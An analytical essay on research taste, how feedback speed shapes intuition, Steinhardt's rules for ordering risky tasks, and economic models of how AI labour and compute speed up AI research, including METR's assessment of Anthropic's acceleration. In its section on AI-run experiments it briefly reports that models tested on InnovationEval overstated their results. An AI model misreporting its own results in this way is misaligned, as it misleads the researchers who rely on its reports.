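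### Where good intuition comes from

Researchers can't test most of their ideas, so they rely on research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth the effort. Much of this skill is intuition. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when people should trust an expert's intuition. The two psychologists expected to disagree because Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions almost instantly, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong.

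They agreed that the environment must be regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen, and that people must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before blood tests do. Long-term political forecasting meets neither, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

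Quick feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A research leader could make a similar mistake by giving favourite ideas the best engineers and the most computing power. The extra resources would make those ideas succeed more often, and the leader would gain unwarranted confidence in their own judgement.

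Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because wrong intuitions feel much like right ones. Experts can also be skilled at one part of their job and not at another. Kahneman was especially interested in people such as financial analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements but "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on long-term ones.

AI researchers are in a similar position. The waits in this table are rough and vary between laboratories.

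| Judgement | Typical wait for an answer | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Will this code run? | Seconds to minutes | Very clear |
| Is this learning rate too high for a small model? | Minutes to hours | Usually clear |
| Will this change lower a small model's loss? | Minutes to days | Clear after enough repeats |
| Will the gain hold in a full-sized model? | Weeks to months | Often unclear, and few changes get this far |
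| Is this line of research worth a year? | Months to years | Unclear, because tools, effort and luck also matter |

Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that researchers should develop good intuition for the judgements near the top of the table. They have much less chance to do so for those near the bottom, and success with judgements that get fast feedback may make them overconfident about those that get slow feedback.

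### How research taste forms

Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) identifies the same problem. Testing whether an idea is good often takes months, so researchers get only a few pieces of feedback on their taste each year.

When each project takes months, researchers are slow to learn which kinds of ideas work. Suppose one kind of idea works 30% of the time and another works 10% of the time. After four projects of each kind, the better kind will have had more successes only about 60% of the time. After 40 of each, it will be ahead about 98% of the time. At three months per project, the first eight projects take two years and all 80 take 20 years. If each experiment took one day, all 80 would take less than three months.

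Olah's main remedy is feedback that is easier to get, even if it is less accurate. A researcher can list ideas, ask a respected mentor to score each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. Someone who has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try can also see how the untried ideas turn out when other people publish work on them.

A researcher who learns from a mentor's scores learns to predict the mentor's judgment, which may be wrong. The researcher Christian Szegedy, whose reply Olah includes, says that most of his errors came from listening to his mentors' criticisms, and that most of his best work began as ideas everybody had dismissed. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to tell the story.

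Some direct evidence suggests that AI researchers' taste is weak. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asked five researchers in each of five areas of language research to predict which of two ideas would turn out better. Most had published on the topic they judged. The majority vote was right for 48.9% of the 45 pairs, about what guessing would achieve. Counting only the best researcher in each area raised this to 60.0%, but that figure is too high because the study chose those researchers by their scores on the same pairs. An AI system trained for the task scored 64.4%.

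With only 45 pairs, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the experts may have had some skill that the test did not detect. They were also judging other people's ideas without first running a small experiment. Still, researchers often review each other's proposals under these conditions, and the result gives little reason to trust a confident first impression.

### Ordering work by information

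Researchers can also get feedback faster by changing the order of their tasks. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) considers projects in which every step must succeed. He used to start with the easy steps, but often he then reached a hard one that couldn't work and had to throw away the earlier work. He now recommends starting with whichever step gives the most information per unit of time.

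In one of his examples, task A takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while task B takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. Suppose a researcher finds out only at the end of a task whether it has failed, and stops the project if it has.

- A first: 12 + 0.90 × 2 = 13.8 hours on average
- B first: 2 + 0.65 × 12 = 9.8 hours on average

The project has a 58.5% chance of success (0.90 × 0.65) in either order. Doing B first saves four hours on average, because the researcher often avoids working 12 hours on a project that would fail anyway.

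In general, if p is a task's chance of success and t is the time it takes, the researcher should start with the task with the highest (1 − p)/t. Steinhardt says that comparing every possible order soon becomes impractical as tasks are added. But if the tasks are independent, sorting them by this value is enough, because swapping two neighbouring tasks doesn't change the expected time spent on any of the others.

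Steinhardt prefers to assume that a failure can appear at any moment during a task, at a constant rate:

λ = ln(1/p) / t

The researcher then starts with the task that has the highest λ. The two rules can disagree when the choice is close. Steinhardt's other example has an easy task that takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one that takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If failures appear only at the end of a task, starting with the easy task is faster, averaging 246 minutes instead of 252. If failures can appear at any time, starting with the hard task is faster, averaging about 169 minutes instead of 170.

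The order hardly matters in that example, but noticing failures as they happen saves more than an hour. This is a good reason to watch a loss curve during training, or to inspect a few thousand examples before preparing a whole dataset. Steinhardt calls such checks "de-risking" and recommends doing them for every part of a project before completing any part. If one part is hard to build, a researcher can temporarily replace it with a version that cheats, for example by using the test answers. If the system still performs badly, building the real part would probably waste time.

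He also tries to learn more from each failure. Suppose a method has three steps, each with ten possible versions, and works only if all three are right. One failed attempt rules out only one of the 1,000 combinations. But if the researcher can find out why it failed, and the reason applies to every version of one step, a single experiment can rule out the whole method. Fast runs help researchers try combinations, but one experiment that isolates the cause of a failure can rule out as many combinations as hundreds of runs.

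Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before working this way, and then finished a project every four months on average. He admits that other changes contributed and that nobody can estimate the probabilities precisely. The method suits projects with a definite goal better than open-ended exploration, where researchers may not know the steps.

Some laboratories already seem to choose experiments partly for what they can learn from them. *Exploit or Explore?* found that structural biology laboratories, which work out the shapes of molecules, took the value of learning into account when they allocated resources. In simulations where the laboratories stopped exploring, their output and citations fell substantially. These findings support Steinhardt's general idea, though not his particular rules.

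### A trial with AI researchers

Very little of this evidence comes from AI researchers. Carlini, Olah and Steinhardt describe their own experience, and the experiment with 45 pairs of ideas measured researchers' judgement but didn't vary how fast they got feedback. The controlled experiments on delay tested programmers, data analysts and people playing games.

A trial could test whether faster feedback helps researchers learn. The organisers would first train small models with many different changes and keep the results secret. Each participant would then predict the outcomes of the same 40 experiments, one at a time. A random half of the participants would get each result immediately, and the other half would get it the next day. Everyone would see the same number of results, so any difference in learning between the groups would come from the delay.

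Afterwards, participants would predict which change gave the lower loss in each of 100 new pairs, without feedback. They would take a similar test a month later, in case people who get immediate results do better at first but forget more. If participants' true accuracy varies by about 5 percentage points and the test adds another 5 points of random error, the organisers would need about 32 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

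Computing power wouldn't be an obstacle. The 40 practice experiments and the 100 pairs in one test require 240 runs. If each run takes five minutes and is done eight times to reduce noise, one GPU would finish them all in just under a week.

The trial would cover only judgements that researchers can check in minutes with a small model. To study slower ones, a laboratory could ask its researchers to record, at the start of each project, how likely they think it is to succeed and what would count as success. It could also fund a random selection of the projects with low forecasts. After a few years, it could compare all the funded projects' forecasts with their outcomes.

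## How much does faster experimentation speed up AI progress?

A laboratory needs both researchers and chips. If AI tools make the researchers ten times as fast but the number of chips stays the same, progress might speed up several-fold or not at all, depending on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

### A model with two inputs

Most of the debate uses a simple economic model in which progress depends on labour L (research work by people or AI systems) and experiment compute C:

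progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

In this model, progress is the rate at which a laboratory improves its methods, and it equals labour^0.55 × chips^0.45, with both inputs starting at 1. Doubling both inputs doubles progress. Ten times the labour with the same chips multiplies progress by 10^0.55, or about 3.5. The weights 0.55 and 0.45 are a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and nobody has measured them well.

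This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. The elasticity describes how easily one input can replace the other, and a more general formula lets it vary:

progress = (0.55 L^ρ + 0.45 C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and ten times the labour gives 1/(0.055 + 0.45), or about twice the progress. Even unlimited labour would give only 1/0.45, or about 2.2 times the progress. As σ approaches zero, progress comes to depend only on the scarcer input, so extra labour achieves nothing without extra chips.

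| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 10× labour | Progress with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 1.7× |
| 1 | 3.5× | 2.8× |
| 2.58 | 5.1× | 4.2× |

An elasticity of 0.5 also describes a researcher who does one thing at a time. Suppose people's work takes 55% of each experimental cycle and waiting for machines takes 45%. If the people become ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks to 5.5% + 45% = 50.5% of its old length, so the laboratory completes about twice as many cycles. Researchers can do better by working on something else during a run. They can also use extra thinking to save compute, for example by designing smaller experiments or catching a bug before the run starts.

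The model leaves out iteration time, because C is the same whether results arrive one by one or all at the end. Speed matters for labour too, because ten people rarely achieve as much as one person working ten times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* therefore measures "serial labor acceleration". AI gives a fourfold acceleration if the company would be equally happy with no AI and staff who worked four times as fast.

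### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. If chips can easily replace people, a company will buy many more chips per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages. The relationship is

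ln(C/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If w/r doubles and compute per employee quadruples, σ is 2. If compute per employee doesn't change, σ is zero.

The first estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models:

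E = x × C / (compute used for training)

In this version, useful experiments require more compute as models get larger. The factor x accounts for small experiments that predict the results of large ones. If a run a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the standard error was at least 0.18, so the result is consistent with zero, which would mean no substitution.

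The two estimates differ because, relative to wages, calculations became much cheaper but experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive, since those models grew so fast. Companies bought far more calculations per employee, which looks like substitution. But they also spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they had no good replacement for those experiments.

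Neither estimate is reliable. There were only 27 observations, and the staff numbers included people who do no research. The weakest figure is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu assumed was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why the equation fits so well. Denain and Wu later found that final runs account for a minority of research spending, which is another reason to doubt the one-third figure.

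The second version is still useful because it accounts for observation tools. A better instrument or scaling rule can let researchers learn from a smaller run, which raises x. If x rises tenfold, the laboratory can do as many useful experiments as it could with ten times the experiment compute. The gain is smaller where results from small runs don't hold for large models.

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know σ because it affects whether AI that does research could speed up its own improvement without limit, even with a fixed number of chips. Their equation for the quality of a company's methods, A, is

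growth in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is the combined research effort from the two-input formula, and θ sets the overall scale. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, people working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Once AI can replace human researchers, better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, so F rises with A.

Suppose φ is 0.3 and λ is 0.8. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires φ + λ to exceed 1, and their sum is 1.1. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts, so the total is 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.74, which is too low for an explosion. If σ is below 1, φ alone would have to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion. Their two estimates therefore imply opposite forecasts.

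### Experiments run by AI

AI agents can now supply much of the labour. Karpathy's autoresearch agent chose and ran 700 experiments in two days. Each run took about five minutes, so a faster-thinking agent could have run only a few more.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This large improvement came on a task with quick, exact feedback. A laboratory's main training code probably has less room for improvement, because engineers have already spent years on it.

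Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open research problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its supervisor. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work and used about $18,000 of compute. They proposed and ran every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents also worked for perhaps ten times as many hours as the humans, and their method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models.

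Agents do much worse when they have to invent something that works as well as a real advance. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), models had to develop a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen, with a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

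*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had investigated but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but running the experiments was clearly not the main difficulty.

Agents may also be getting better at choosing what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest the next step. A separate model, given the outcome of each session, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. The comparison favours the AI because it includes only moments when the human had chosen badly. The increase between models is more informative,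 though the standard error of each figure is about 4 percentage points.

### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated how much this could speed up research as a whole. If people used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, eight times the code would make a researcher √8, or 2.8, times as productive. With labour's weight of 0.55, overall progress would then be 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast. For progress to be twice as fast, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive.

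The extra code may be worth less than the old code. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's central guess is that Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, in which case the same calculation gives overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. AI also helps with work other than coding, which would raise that figure.

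People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are unreliable. The developers in that trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer. METR (2026) thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but its follow-up experiment gave only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. By then many developers were also unwilling to work without AI, and a randomised trial needs some of them to do so.

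### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR instead measured the progress of a whole company, Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the findings, says that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

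METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Overall, METR thinks the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

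Much of the evidence for an acceleration comes from models that only Anthropic can use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Readers can't check this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR describes as most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided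 its compute between capabilities and safety. METR is confident, however, that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

Progress can also speed up without help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI was doing little research then, so the change shows that a good new training method can nearly double the rate of progress by itself. METR's baseline begins at almost the same time, which means the recent doubling comes on top of that faster pace. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025.

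### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI did cause progress to double, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Improvements in efficiency are called compute multipliers, and are measured by how many times less compute is needed to reach the same performance. If training compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers must account for the whole acceleration. Suppose compute and multipliers each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four, the multipliers must now contribute three, so they must grow three times as fast. If they used to contribute two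 thirds of progress, the same doubling requires them to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates that they must grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so progress on methods is proportional to the square root of labour. Growing the multipliers two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour (2² to 3²). Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required labour keeps rising. Her rough estimate for today is ten times the labour, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

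The first step is the least certain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from Epoch AI, warns that estimates of progress in methods can change by almost a factor of ten when some of their assumptions change, and that much of the progress credited to methods may come from better data.

Cotra's reasoning also implies that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is probably above 0.5. If it were 0.5, even unlimited labour could make methods improve only 2.2 times as fast, less than the 2.5 to 3 times she thinks likely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that METR's result rules out the view that a shortage of compute would cancel out faster labour, though he still thinks compute could hold back progress later.

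With ten times the labour, progress is 3.0 times as fast if the elasticity σ is 0.8 and 3.5 times as fast if it is 1, a difference too small to detect in METR's data. With a thousand times the labour, progress is 11 times as fast if σ is 0.8 and 45 times as fast if it is 1. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its rate of progress with little trouble and still run short of compute before research was fully automated.

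### Was it the extra chips?

Davidson and Cotra both assume that experiment compute has not grown unusually fast. METR ruled out only training compute as a cause of faster progress. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this leaves out the chips researchers use to test ideas. When AI lets people write experiments faster, each additional chip for running them becomes more valuable, so a sensible company would also increase experiment compute.

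If AI makes researchers twice as productive and the company doubles its experiment compute to match, progress doubles. The increase in labour productivity alone would multiply progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra compute alone by 2^0.45, or 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, labour's share of the gain is 55%. Splitting the 80% that METR credits to AI in the same proportion gives 44% to AI's effect on labour and 36% to compute, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

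This would greatly change Cotra's estimate. If methods are improving 2.5 times as fast and experiment compute has stayed on its old trend, Greenblatt's weights imply that labour is 5.3 times as productive. If experiment compute is at twice its old trend, they imply that labour is only 3.0 times as productive. If labour productivity and experiment compute have risen by the same factor, that factor is 2.5.

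Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made them more useful, METR could fairly credit AI with the extra chips as well as the extra labour. But a government deciding whether to limit experiment compute needs to know what would happen if AI kept improving and the number of chips didn't increase. In the example, progress would be 1.46 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Tadepalli thinks his result favours such limits.

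The distinction also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing this mainly on what it expects from future models.

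Tadepalli shows what a sensible company would do, but not what Anthropic did. A company has to buy extra chips for experiments or take them from training and customers, and the more chips it moves, the more valuable those left in their current uses become. A sensible company would therefore increase its experiment chips by less than its labour grew.

Total spending doesn't show whether experiment compute caused AI progress to accelerate. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If experiment compute also grew fourfold each year, it would multiply research input by 4^0.45, or about 1.9, annually. But it would have had the same effect before October 2025. Experiment compute could explain an acceleration only if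 its growth sped up, and the spending figures don't isolate that growth because they also include the cost of serving customers.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, which gives some evidence from a second company. Standard scaling laws imply that the decline should have slowed if OpenAI had kept the same methods and increased its compute steadily.

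This is strong evidence that something changed, and it doesn't depend on benchmarks where models already score near the maximum. But it doesn't show that AI caused the change. OpenAI could have increased training compute unusually fast, found better methods, or trained on text more like the code used for the test. The sevenfold figure can't be compared directly with METR's twofold one, because loss and the benchmark index have different units. Loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which may account for much of the progress in METR's index.

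### What companies disclose about their compute

Outsiders would need to know how much compute Anthropic has used for experiments over time to decide between Cotra's and Tadepalli's views. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that laboratories report how they allocate compute. It describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

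The published shares of Anthropic's research and development compute cover one week, 13–20 July 2026. Safety work used about 6% and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If "AI-driven" means that AI led the work, people were still directing most of the research. That would fit METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Because both figures are shares, they don't show how much research compute there was or whether it was growing faster than before.

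According to the press report that Whitfill and Wu used, OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024. Epoch AI also publishes outside estimates of how much compute five large developers use, but these totals combine research, training and serving users.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a much more detailed system for checking whether companies have slowed down. Each company would log every job with its owner, chip type, time, code and data, convert the chips to a common unit, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen estimate that additional safeguards could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat.

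Their main category, "capabilities R&D", combines small experiments with the training of new models, so the published totals wouldn't resolve this dispute. An auditor could resolve it by using the logs to separate experiments from final training runs and giving monthly totals for each since early 2024, along with the number of research staff. If experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend after October 2025, Tadepalli's explanation would fail and Cotra's high estimate of labour would become more likely. If it rose to two or three times that trend, much of the acceleration would be due to chips. Anthropic could give these figures as ratios without revealing how many chips it has.

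### A trial of labour against chips

Even a complete record would leave the elasticity uncertain, because companies usually increase labour and compute together. A laboratory could vary them separately by using AI agents as the researchers. It would give teams of agents the same starting model and the same number of days, and randomly assign each team to one of four conditions:

- the standard amount of agent labour and experiment compute
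- ten times the labour
- ten times the compute
- ten times both

The trial should add labour by making the agents work faster while keeping their number fixed, so that it doesn't also test how well they coordinate. Each team's score would be the number of times it halved the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, checked afterwards on fresh runs.

With Greenblatt's weights, ten times the labour should multiply progress by 3.5 if the elasticity, σ, is 1 and by 2.0 if it is 0.5. If teams in the same condition typically differ by a factor of about 2.2, the laboratory would need around 30 teams in each condition for an 80% chance of distinguishing these two results. Testing ten times the compute alone would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the elasticity. Increasing both labour and compute tenfold should multiply progress by ten whatever the elasticity, unless returns diminish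 as research effort grows.

The laboratory should repeat the trial with models of several sizes. If Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, extra labour should help less as the required experiments get larger, and a trial with only five-minute runs would not show this.
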